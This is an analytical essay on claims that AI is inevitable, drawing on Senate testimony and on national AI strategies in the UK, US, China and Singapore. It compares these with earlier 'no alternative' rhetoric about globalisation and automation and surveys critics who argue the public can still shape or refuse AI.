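The Senate hearings that Leach analysed give a better view of officials using the claim in an argument than government strategies do, because strategies contain only what governments have already decided to say in public. Leach read 15 hours of testimony, coded short passages and grouped them into themes. Leach reports that three beliefs came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values. Leach did the coding alone and gives representative examples without counting them, so the study does not establish how common each belief was.

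Leach also gives inconsistent numbers of witnesses, writing first that 21 people testified and later that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix lists 21 people, with eight solely in the technology industry and three more, including the researcher Yoshua Bengio, partly in it. Two others used to work in the industry. Leach therefore overstates the case in writing that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry, especially as Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

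According to Leach, industry witnesses used inevitability to argue that laws limiting the spread of AI were neither possible nor desirable. William Dally of Nvidia is the main example, but he also supported licensing for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine. His written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), argues that AI rules would work only if every major power took part, because the genie is out of the bottle and no nation controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. Although he thought nobody could stop AI from spreading, he told the senators that humans "will always decide how much decision-making power to cede".

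Requiring every major power to agree can be a sincere call for a treaty or a way to delay national laws until one exists. Nvidia had an interest in that delay, because the United States had restricted sales of the company's most advanced chips to China since 2022. The claim about chokepoints was also open to dispute. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei had told the same subcommittee that there were "bottlenecks" in the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*).

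Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor to argue for regulation. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing in May 2023, he compared AI to the car, which solved New York's horse manure problem but came to kill tens of thousands of people a year, and which several federal agencies now regulate. He said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing, then added that there was "no way to stop this moving forward" before asking the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus how to set up an agency for AI. Marcus accepted that existing AI was here to stay, but not that all future AI was inevitable. He said there were "more genies yet to come from more bottles", such as machines that can improve themselves, and that people might never want to build some of them.

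At a hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal took one sentence to dismiss the idea of pausing AI, comparing the industry to a gold rush with no rules. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to believe that no law would slow or "meaningfully shape" AI. This is fair about slowing AI but not about shaping it, because at the same hearing Blumenthal supported a national body to license AI, a duty to report accidents, a right for people to sue, and "a cop on the AI beat". His office's account of the hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, opens with his warning about what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it".

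Both senators treated AI's arrival as a reason to control it. Leach is right that their belief that AI was unstoppable narrowed the choices, because regulation that would slow AI down dropped out of the discussion. But that belief does not explain why Congress failed to create the agency, since the senators who held it were among those asking for one.

In 2025, the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Sam Altman had suggested in 2023 licensing models above a certain level of compute or capability, but at this hearing he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that the winner of the race between the United States and China would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world".

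### "Rivals will build it" and "our citizens must adopt it"

Smith's remark joins two claims that governments often make together. The first is that rivals will build advanced AI, so the country should build it too. This is the reasoning behind an arms race, and it leads to targets for chips, data centres and researchers. The second is that the country's own people must use AI or become poorer, which leads to targets for training, sales and public services. A government can believe one without the other. It could develop AI for its armed forces but keep it out of schools, or buy AI from abroad and encourage everybody to use it.

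The British government makes both claims. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in his foreword to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the plan, wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He recommended that the state provide researchers with at least twenty times as much computing power by 2030. He expected demand for computing to keep growing, so Britain would have to "run to stand still". He also told the government to "push hard" on adoption, first by using AI in public services and then by encouraging companies to use it.

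A year later, ministers reported that they had carried out 38 of his 50 recommendations. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report promises to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, nearly a third of everyone employed in Britain. Ministers also want Britain to be "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7". This second target makes adoption a race that only one country can win, so if every G7 government set it, six would miss it however useful AI had become to their citizens. It also rewards speed, although a hospital that tests a tool for an extra year may end up using it better.

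The United States puts more weight on rivals. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring that the country is in a race for global dominance. It calls for faster permits for data centres, more electricity and stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports. These limits make sense only if American officials reject Dally's claim that there is no chokepoint. The White House also complained that large organisations were adopting AI too slowly. It told federal agencies to give chatbots, and training in using them, to all employees whose work could benefit.

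China has the most ambitious adoption targets. Its 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, launched the "AI Plus" initiative to put AI into industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party then included the initiative in its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026.

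| Country | Targets that follow from "rivals will build it" | Targets that follow from "our citizens must adopt it" |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Twenty times as much public computing power by 2030 | 10 million workers trained by 2030; fastest adoption in the G7 |
| United States | More data centres and power; tighter chip controls | Chatbots for all federal employees who could benefit |
| China | Leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Over 70% use of agents and smart devices by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |

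Singapore has about six million people and cannot expect to outbuild any of these countries. But its second national AI strategy, published in December 2023, describes a shift from treating AI as an opportunity to treating it as a necessity, and sets a goal of tripling the number of AI specialists to 15,000. A small trading country fears losing business to other places more than it fears a rival building superintelligence.

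The adoption of AI is less inevitable than its development, because a government decides what its own schools and hospitals buy but has little say over what a foreign laboratory builds. If people were certain to adopt AI at the desired speed, governments would not need targets, courses and subsidies. Officials can answer that AI will spread anyway and that they only want it to spread sooner or more fairly. That may be true, but then the urgency comes from competition with other countries, and officials have to argue for it on that basis.

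### Trump's refusal to slow down

President Trump's statements of September 2026 are closer to the opposite of claims that AI is inevitable, although they sound like such claims. After Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a "strong and smart" president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

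When Trump vowed not to slow AI, he assumed that it could be slowed. He was announcing a decision, and he could have made a different one. On the same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, so he did not think that AI had to develop without any supervision either. His statements are good evidence that the American government will not choose to slow AI in the near future, but they are no evidence that it couldn't.

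When one government rules out slowing AI development, it makes the claim of inevitability more plausible in other countries. A British or Singaporean minister who hears the American president say this has more reason to expect rapid progress. For that minister, advanced AI may really be close to inevitable, because someone else decides whether to slow down.

### The case for preparing

Governments can defend their strategies without claiming that anything is inevitable. Clifford wrote that "no one can say with certainty" what AI will look like in ten years. He thought experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue, and he called preparing for it an "asymmetric bet" because preparing too little was much riskier than preparing too much. If progress slowed, he argued, Britain would still benefit from existing AI and a better-trained workforce. If progress stayed rapid, foreigners would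 make the important decisions for a country without a stake in AI.

Mark Zuckerberg reasoned in the same way about data centres. If being unprepared would be five times as bad for a country as preparing needlessly, preparing is worthwhile once the chance of rapid progress is above one in six. A minister who thinks rapid progress is more likely than not therefore has a strong case for acting, and this need not be fatalism, since people don't usually call it fatalism to build flood defences when the odds of a flood are much lower.

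But the argument does not show what a government should do. Needless preparation wastes little if it means teaching people skills they can use in other jobs, and much more if it means building a data centre that stands half empty. Adopting AI quickly may also do harm, for instance if a school comes to rely on a tutoring program that teaches badly, and governments should weigh that harm even if progress continues. Preparing can also mean learning to control AI. The UK government's progress report lists £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, alongside £2 billion for computing power and up to £500 million for British AI companies.

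The argument also assumes that a country cannot affect how fast AI progresses, so it is a better defence for smaller countries. The assumption is nearly right for Singapore and largely right for Britain, although Britain is home to Google DeepMind. It is wrong for the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. If either government spends more on AI, relaxes its rules or announces that it will never slow down, rapid progress becomes more likely. An American official who says that the country must prepare for rapid progress is therefore partly predicting the results of American policy.

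Britain's spending also shows how preparation can start to resemble the lock-in that Bareis and Katzenbach describe. According to a UK government summary, companies have pledged £68 billion of investment since January 2025. Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations a second) in a year, and the target for 2030 is 420. A later government could quickly cancel a training course, but it would find it much harder to turn away data centre owners whom its predecessors had invited, or towns that had come to depend on the data centres.

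### Laws that choose what AI will be like

Some laws assume that AI is coming but still ban particular uses of it. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited several practices. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or to manipulate them covertly into decisions that cause serious harm. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

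Companies were already selling emotion recognition software when European lawmakers barred employers from using it, whatever their competitors in other countries were doing. The ban counts against the view that a technology which exists will spread wherever it is profitable. But lawmakers gave up little, since the software's accuracy was doubtful and no country's security depended on it. The bans would be a stronger precedent if they covered something that governments badly wanted. The law is weaker where governments did want the technology. Police may use live face recognition in public places for certain serious cases, and military uses fall outside the Act.

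It is also too early to say how well the bans work, because authorities could not impose fines until August 2025. And the bans do not prohibit the development of advanced AI, so a company can train a superintelligent system in Europe without breaking them, provided it follows the Act's other rules.

The EU, China and the US disagree about much of AI policy, but each has banned some uses of AI. The EU still wants 75% of its companies to use AI, cloud computing or large-scale data analysis by 2030. China likewise combines its target of 90% with rules from 2023 that require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI.

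## What happened to earlier claims that globalisation and automation left no alternative?

Long before governments urged citizens to adopt AI or fall behind, political leaders made similar claims about world trade, and others made them about automatic machinery. Enough time has passed to compare some of those claims with what happened.

### From Thatcher to Blair

Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, defended her economic policy with the words "there is no alternative" so often that colleagues nicknamed her Tina, after the initials. She used an early version in her *Speech to Conservative Women's Conference* of May 1980. She admitted that her plan to reduce inflation by holding down public spending and pay would not be popular, but believed people accepted that there was "no real alternative". Later in the speech she described an alternative herself, which was to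 go on as before, with higher taxes, more borrowing and more inflation. So she was calling other policies worse, not impossible. The following March, 364 economists said in a public statement that there were better policies.

In the 1990s, centre-left leaders began to describe globalisation, the growing movement of goods, money and people across borders, as inevitable. President Bill Clinton told students in Hanoi in November 2000 that globalisation was "the economic equivalent of a force of nature" and that no one could turn it off (The White House, 2000, *Remarks by the President to Vietnam National University*). Tony Blair told his party's conference in 2005 that people who wanted to stop and debate globalisation "might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer" (Blair, 2005, *Tony Blair's speech in full*).

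Both men were describing something that governments were still negotiating. Clinton's speech celebrated a new trade agreement, and he told the students that only Vietnam could decide whether to keep opening its markets. The United States had banned trade with Vietnam until 1994. Blair compared globalisation to the arrival of autumn, but he wanted Europe and America to push for more open markets at talks that December. His argument was better than that comparison, because China and India had much cheaper labour and could import the latest technology, and Britain could not stop them from competing.

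Watson and Hay (2003), in *The Discourse of Globalisation and the Logic of No Alternative*, examined how Blair's Labour Party came to adopt this view before it won power in 1997. They found three arguments for the same conclusion:

- A single world market punishes any government that spends too freely.
- Politicians depend on business owners for jobs and growth, so owners who can move their money abroad can effectively veto high taxes.
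- Politicians are tempted to let inflation rise for the sake of votes, so investors will trust them only if they tie their own hands.

Labour's leaders combined all three arguments, and within days of taking office they gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Watson and Hay conclude that Labour used globalisation to make policies it had chosen look necessary. They show that Labour blurred the distinction between "inevitable" and "desirable", but this does not prove Blair was insincere. Labour behaved as a party would if the second argument were true, but Watson and Hay point out that this does not make it true.

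In a 2002 paper comparing Britain, France, Germany and Italy, Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond found that leaders often appealed to an external constraint, but the constraint varied. British leaders pointed to globalisation, while Italian leaders relied more on the conditions for joining the euro. Hay and Rosamond argue that once politicians treat such a constraint as a fact, it limits what they consider possible, however strict it really is.

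France provides a small test of the claim that there was no alternative. In 1995 its prime minister, Alain Juppé, defended a package of welfare reforms partly as a way to qualify for the euro, which required France to limit its government deficit. Huge strikes forced him to drop the changes to public-sector pensions, but France found other ways to meet the limit and adopted the euro with the first group of countries in 1999.

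### Did open economies have to cut taxes and welfare?

Economists can check a prediction that follows from Labour's second argument. Because companies can move abroad more easily than workers can, governments that compete for companies would cut taxes on capital and then run short of money for welfare.

Public spending did not collapse. *Globalization, Redistribution, and the Size of Government* (Espinoza, Ostry and Zhang, 2019) studied about 100 democracies from 1970 to 2015 and found that more open economies had bigger governments. Trade may not explain this pattern, because small countries tend to have both more trade and larger governments, and a government's policies can also affect trade. To isolate the effect of trade, the paper used the growth of air freight, which brought some countries much closer to their trading partners than others. Greater exposure to trade led governments to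 spend more on labour programmes and family benefits, perhaps because voters who face foreign competition want more protection.

But the tax burden shifted. Trade raised taxes on income from work and lowered taxes on income from capital. Espinoza and colleagues also cite an estimate that when one rich country cuts its corporate tax rate by 10 percentage points, others cut theirs by 7. Suppose two countries both react this way, and the first makes an initial cut of 10 points. If x and y are their total cuts, then

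x = 10 + 0.7y and y = 0.7x

which gives cuts of about 20 and 14 points. That is heavy pressure, but it fades with each round and does not have to drive rates to zero.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its members' average headline corporate tax rate fell from 32.3% in 2000 to 24.1% in 2025, but has barely moved since 2019. Hungary's rate was 9% in 2025 and France's was 36.1%, including a temporary surcharge, so despite the pressure to cut rates, governments evidently still had a lot of room to set their own.

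In developing countries, taxes on capital rose instead. *Globalisation and the effective taxation of capital versus labour* (Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues, 2022) calculated the tax rate that owners of capital actually paid in 150 countries. In rich countries the rate fell from almost 40% in the decades after the Second World War to about 30% in 2018. In developing countries it doubled from 10% to 20% over about three decades. Trade moved business there from small informal firms to large companies, which tax officials can monitor more easily.

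The evidence on spending is less settled. Busemeyer (2009), in *From myth to reality*, looked at changes in openness and spending instead of their levels, and warned that it was premature to conclude that globalisation had not harmed public spending. Watson and Hay themselves accept that welfare became less generous in most rich countries, after allowing for ageing populations, unemployment and rising health costs. Globalisation seems to have made some policies harder, especially taxing companies that could leave, while still leaving governments more than one way to respond.

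### The return of tariffs

Blair also told his party that using tariffs to protect an industry "doesn't work today", because the dam holding back the global economy had burst. Twenty years later, the United States raised its tariffs. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* that Yale University's Budget Lab estimates the average American tariff rose from 2.5% in January 2025 to nearly 23% that April, and stood at 11.2% in November 2026. It would reach 13.9% if tariffs proposed that month took effect.

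Other methods give lower figures. The rating agency Fitch put the average US tariff rate at 7.4% in July 2026, or 8.4% if Americans had kept buying the 2024 mix of imports, according to Lanka Business Online's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls to 7.4% on Latest Tariffs* (2026). Even 7.4% is about three times the January 2025 rate.

Governments have also returned to supporting chosen industries. In 2022 the US Congress set aside about $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, and in August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel.

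These policies refute the claim that governments could no longer shut out foreign competition, but not the milder claim that doing so is costly. A week after announcing his largest tariffs in April 2025, President Trump suspended most of them for 90 days when investors sold American government bonds. Labour's leaders had feared a similar reaction from investors in the 1990s. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers (McClelland and Wong 2026, *TPC Tariff Tracker*). He then reimposed many of them under other laws.

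World trade has grown anyway. Business Standard's *WTO downgrades global trade growth forecast to 0.5% for next year* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the World Trade Organization (WTO) expected trade in goods to grow by only 0.5% in 2026. Global Times' *WTO raises 2026 global merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9 pct* (2026) reports that the WTO later raised this forecast to 3.9%. This growth is weak support for Clinton's claim that globalisation is a force of nature, because goods such as chips and servers for AI accounted for 47% of it in the first half of the year, and the American tariffs largely exempt electronics and semiconductors. Trade did fall where tariffs were high. In early 2026, American imports from China were 43% below their 2024 level.

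Globalisation had already reversed once. The economist John Maynard Keynes recalled that before 1914 a prosperous Londoner could order goods from the whole world and regarded this as "normal, certain, and permanent". Two world wars and the tariffs of the 1930s ended that period, and trade took decades to recover its share of the world economy.

### Record-playback and numerical control

Governments can change trade rules by signing a document, so the history of automation may be a better guide to AI than the history of globalisation. The historian David Noble studied one episode in detail in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts.

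Record-playback stored a machinist's skill on magnetic tape. The machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back made the machine repeat them. In numerical control, staff in an office worked out the path of the cutting tool from a drawing, turned it into numbers and punched them into a tape that drove the machine. This moved much of the planning away from the machinist.

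General Electric and other companies had built working record-playback machines by the late 1940s, but did little to develop the market for them. The US Air Force instead funded a numerical control project based on the ideas of John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Few manufacturers wanted such an expensive system. The Air Force then created a market by buying more than 100 of the machines for its contractors' factories.

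Noble thought several motives favoured numerical control. The Air Force wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft and cared less about cost than a commercial buyer would. The MIT engineers liked a mathematical method that did not depend on a worker's hands. Managers had just been through the great strikes of 1945 and 1946, and numerical control offered them a way to set the pace of work. Noble concluded that numerical control was chosen because of military money and managers' wish for control, not technical merit.

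Critics reply that he understated the technical advantages of numerical control. A machinist cannot easily guide a cutter by hand along a surface that curves in several directions, so there may be no good performance to record. A recording also preserves every hesitation, and a small design change can mean recording the part again, whereas a programmer can change a few numbers. Numerical control could also benefit as computers later became cheaper. J. Francis Reintjes, who had directed the MIT laboratory, describes its development in *Numerical Control* (1991) largely as the solution to an engineering problem.

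The critics are probably right about aircraft parts, but their case is weaker for the simpler parts that most workshops made. Record-playback later proved useful for spray painting, where factories taught robots by having a worker guide the arm through the job once. The Air Force paid to improve only the other method, so nobody knows how good record-playback could have become.

Computerised machine tools prevailed over rival methods, but they did not determine who would control the work. Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories that used these tools in the early 1980s. German firms more often let machinists write and adjust the programs, while British firms tended to give that job to separate staff. The machines were similar, but Germany had more workers with the training to program them.

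### Can people choose the direction of technology?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a broader version of Noble's argument in *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology automatically raises wages. In their account, wages rise if a technology makes an additional worker more valuable, for example by creating new tasks, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. A self-checkout machine does little to meet either condition, since it replaces cashiers and saves the shop only a modest amount.

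Some economists argue that whether technology replaces workers or helps them depends on choices about research, taxes and labour law. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. A firm could therefore save money by automating a job even if the machine did it no better. Tax competition between countries may have added to this bias by pushing down taxes on capital.

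There is good evidence that incentives affect what people invent. When the American Civil War cut off Britain's main supply of cotton in the 1860s, manufacturers turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and process. Walker Hanlon (2015) found a burst of British patents for machines that dealt with those problems. Because this was an unplanned response to a shortage, it is weaker evidence that a government could deliberately steer invention towards a social goal.

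Governments would also have to know in advance which inventions will help workers, and that is often unclear. Cash machines took over the main task of bank tellers, but they also made branches cheaper to run. American banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers kept rising for years, so a policy against cash machines in 1975 might not have protected any workers.

Another difficulty is that if replacing workers is much cheaper, firms that do it may drive out those that don't, as the founders of Mechanize expect. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that laws and taxes help determine what is cheaper. Their answer is more convincing for a hospital or a shop, which competes mainly with others under the same laws, than for an exporter.

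### Forecasts of lost jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used these judgements in a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on how much each required abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They classed jobs with a probability above 70% as "high risk".

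Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92% chance of automation, but only 4% of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Using survey data on individual workers' tasks, Arntz and colleagues lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk to 9%. A later OECD study of 32 countries, using a similar approach, found 14%.

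American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. This growth refutes the many people who read Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of unemployment, but not Frey and Osborne themselves, who estimated what machines might become able to do rather than how many jobs would disappear. Their ranking of jobs was also somewhat informative. An OECD study of 21 countries found that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones.

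In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. In 2025 hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, but not about the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a program could do it better than radiologists without replacing them.

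The latest evidence is more worrying, but only for some workers. In a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap, particularly in technology companies. Forecasters have been wrong about which jobs machines would threaten, as well as how many. Frey and Osborne gave people who develop software applications only a 4% chance of automation, but software developers were among the young workers affected in earlier research by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues.

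None of this guarantees that employment will hold up. Earlier machines left many tasks that only people could do, and AGI, by most definitions, would leave far fewer. The record gives more reason to doubt confident predictions of when mass automation will happen than to doubt that it could happen.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The earlier claims most closely resemble claims about what form AI must take. Blair and Clinton were right that competition limited what governments could do, but countries under the same pressure still chose different taxes and different ways of organising factories. Claims that AI must replace workers, or must belong to a few large companies, deserve the same suspicion. Noble's case supports this more directly than trade does, because it involved a choice between technologies and a government settled that choice as the buyer. But both options were kinds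 of automation, and nobody in his account was deciding whether to automate machine tools at all.

The comparison is much weaker for the claim that advanced AI will arrive. Governments make trade rules by law and treaty, and a government that regrets opening its markets can close them again within months, but it cannot erase the knowledge of how to build something. After the United States raised its tariffs, people still knew how to build the container ships that had made trade so cheap.

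Trade also needs the consent of both sides, so the United States could cut its imports from China without persuading anyone else to do the same. A single government cannot end AI development by withdrawing from it, because other countries that already have the chips and the skills can train models without its permission. A government's withdrawal has more effect if it controls something that other developers have to import, such as advanced chips.

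## Does talk of inevitability take decisions away from the public?

Leaders who said that globalisation left no alternative were also telling voters that there was little to vote on. Many critics of the technology industry make the same complaint about AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. People in charge describe something they have chosen as a fact.
2. Anyone who objects then looks unrealistic, as if they were objecting to the weather.
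3. The debate narrows from whether to do the thing to how to adapt to it.
4. The people who made the first choice go on to make the later ones.

In 2025, for example, Ohio State University made learning to use AI compulsory for its students. If administrators say AI is the future of work, a lecturer who doubts that philosophy students need the training seems to be denying that future, even though she only disagrees about the curriculum. In meetings, staff then turn to which tools to buy and how to catch students who cheat.

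This complaint could be fair even if advanced AI were certain to arrive. In *The inevitability fetish*, the Substack writer jodi7768 separates three claims that people conflate when they call AI inevitable: you can't stop it, you shouldn't stop it, and you should extend it as fast as you can. The second and third don't follow from the first. For example, everyone will die, but hardly anybody concludes that people should die sooner. Voters who accept that AI is coming can still want a say in who owns it and what schools do with it.

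### Winner, Zuboff and Sacasas

In a 1998 column in MIT Technology Review, Langdon Winner, who taught science and technology studies at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed a "law of self-fulfilling prophecy". He complained about a Forbes article on electronic tracking that warned of Orwell's *1984* but ended, "Let the chips fall where they may." The journalist had described a political problem and then treated it as too late to solve. Winner feared that people who should help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology would "abdicate their civic responsibility".

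Later events only partly support him. The European Union adopted a broad privacy law in 2016, so eighteen years of such talk had not made legislation impossible. But by then companies had built a huge business on tracking people, and it was much harder to restrict.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied surveillance capitalism, the business of selling predictions of people's behavior, and called the way its leaders talk "inevitabilism". Google at first used data about people's searches to improve its results, then found that advertisers would pay for predictions of what people would do. In Zuboff's account, the industry presents this business decision as a property of digital technology. *Don’t Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*, from Smith School of Business, reports that she told an audience that inevitability rhetoric "is designed to render us helpless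 and passive". In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, so democracies can restrict or even outlaw it. They could do so without giving up search engines, because the technology is separate from this way of making money from it.

In The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, the writer L. M. Sacasas observes that people who claim to believe AI is inevitable seem oddly determined to impose it. His examples are Ohio State's policy, Purdue University's similar graduation requirement, and software updates that add AI features nobody asked for. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Paris (2026) adds that users have trouble turning AI off in email and search engines.

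Sacasas's version is easier to test than Winner's or Zuboff's, because researchers can count compulsory courses and switches that are on by default. It also explains how usage figures can mislead, since a company that adds AI to every search and then reports how many people use AI is counting people who never chose it. A university could reply that it requires AI training, as it requires statistics, because graduates will need it. That is a respectable reason, but lecturers and students can dispute it, which they can't do if the university says it has no choice.

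Sacasas also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that the myth of inevitability was "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Weizenbaum worried that scientists and officials could use the myth to avoid responsibility for what they build. Hinton's "normal excuse" is an example. On this view, the claim could do harm even if it persuaded no one among the public.

### From criticism to refusal

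Other critics think the public should be able to reject AI altogether. In *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech* (2024), Tacheva, Appedu and Wright examined more than 1,200 items, including company statements, policy briefs, media stories and scholarly papers. They trace the idea of a single path of progress to the European colonisation of the Americas, and conclude that reforming the industry is not enough. They support a movement for "AI abolition", which asks whether systems of surveillance and exploitation should exist at all.

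Tacheva and colleagues argue that this way of talking limits what people can imagine and do. Researchers can use a large collection of texts to show that a phrase is common among people who write about AI, but they would also have to study readers to show that it limits anyone's imagination.

Masoumeh Iran Mansouri and David Bailey of the University of Birmingham call AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation" in *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025). In an August 2025 article, Bailey and Mansouri say people can resist by giving up a product, suing, lobbying, striking or obstructing. In San Francisco, for example, protesters disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) classifies resistance in a similar way but gives more room to people who want to build different kinds of AI.

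These methods have had different results. Driverless taxis have spread to more cities since the traffic cone protests. Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract after striking for 148 days in 2023, partly because they feared studios would have chatbots write bad scripts and pay writers a lower rate to fix them. Under the contract, studios cannot count a chatbot's output as a writer's work to reduce that writer's pay, or force writers to use AI.

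The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also cite the writers' strike as evidence that people have a choice. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, a summary of their book, they argue that people who sell AI "would like us to voluntarily give up our agency". They recommend regulation, labour contracts, individual refusal and ridicule.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe a Senate forum in late 2023 that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probabilities of disaster ("p(doom)") and of a good outcome ("p(hope)"). The answers for doom ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna object that such numbers have no factual basis and distract from people whom AI has already harmed. For example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020 because a face recognition system had wrongly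 matched him to a thief.

Like any overall forecast, the answers to Schumer's question also didn't show how much depended on what senators decided. Detroit provides an example of a decision about an existing technology. After Williams sued, the city agreed in 2024 that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, calling inevitability a "decoy", one of five topics that draw critics' attention away from the small group of companies and investors who are gaining power. They argue that even critics can help this group. For instance, when a company invites residents to help design an AI system, the residents discuss how to make it fairer, and their participation makes the system look certain to be built.

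This describes many consultations well. But Vertesi and colleagues also treat debates about AI's safety, its regulation and its effect on jobs as decoys, so nearly anything a critic says can count as helping the industry, which makes their argument hard to test. A fairer test of a consultation is whether the people consulted have the power to block what is proposed.

### Critics make deterministic claims too

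In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev looked for determinism in one text from each of three groups that disagree about nearly everything else. They chose a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, to represent people who fear extinction; Andreessen's manifesto to represent those who want to speed AI up; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research, to represent critics of present harms. They compared the texts' visions of the future, their views of society, the role they give to science and how much power they leave to people.

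They found a kind of determinism in all three texts. Each presents its own remedy as the only thing that could change the outcome. MIRI expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments build an international "off switch". Andreessen expects free markets to bring abundance unless governments interfere. DAIR expects AI to reinforce existing inequalities unless communities take control of research.

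Oldenburg and Papyshev use the word "determinism" too broadly, however. MIRI and DAIR both say "inevitable unless we act", which is a call for a decision, and DAIR defends the right not to build a technology. The paper also bases its conclusions about three movements on only three texts. It then finds deterministic logic in the policies of the European Union, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. It criticises the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into fixed categories of risk, but the Act lets the European Commission add new uses to the high-risk list. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how these stories reach policymakers.

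Their comparison is still useful for the third step of the critics' argument, because a debate can also narrow when people insist that only one remedy will work. A legislator who hears that only a worldwide halt matters may see no point in a modest law on reporting accidents.

boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, makes a related criticism. She is the technology researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case and later co-wrote the paper on decoys. She defines determinism as the belief that if we do x, then y is bound to follow. By that definition, "social media will destroy democracy" is as deterministic as "social media will connect the world". She thinks critics have incentives to talk this way, because funders like it and it makes for good opinion pieces.

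boyd prefers to ask how a technology changes the chances of different futures, as a doctor does with a treatment. Chemotherapy helps some patients more than others, so a good doctor tries it, watches the results and adjusts. boyd would like similar ways of checking what AI does to an industry.

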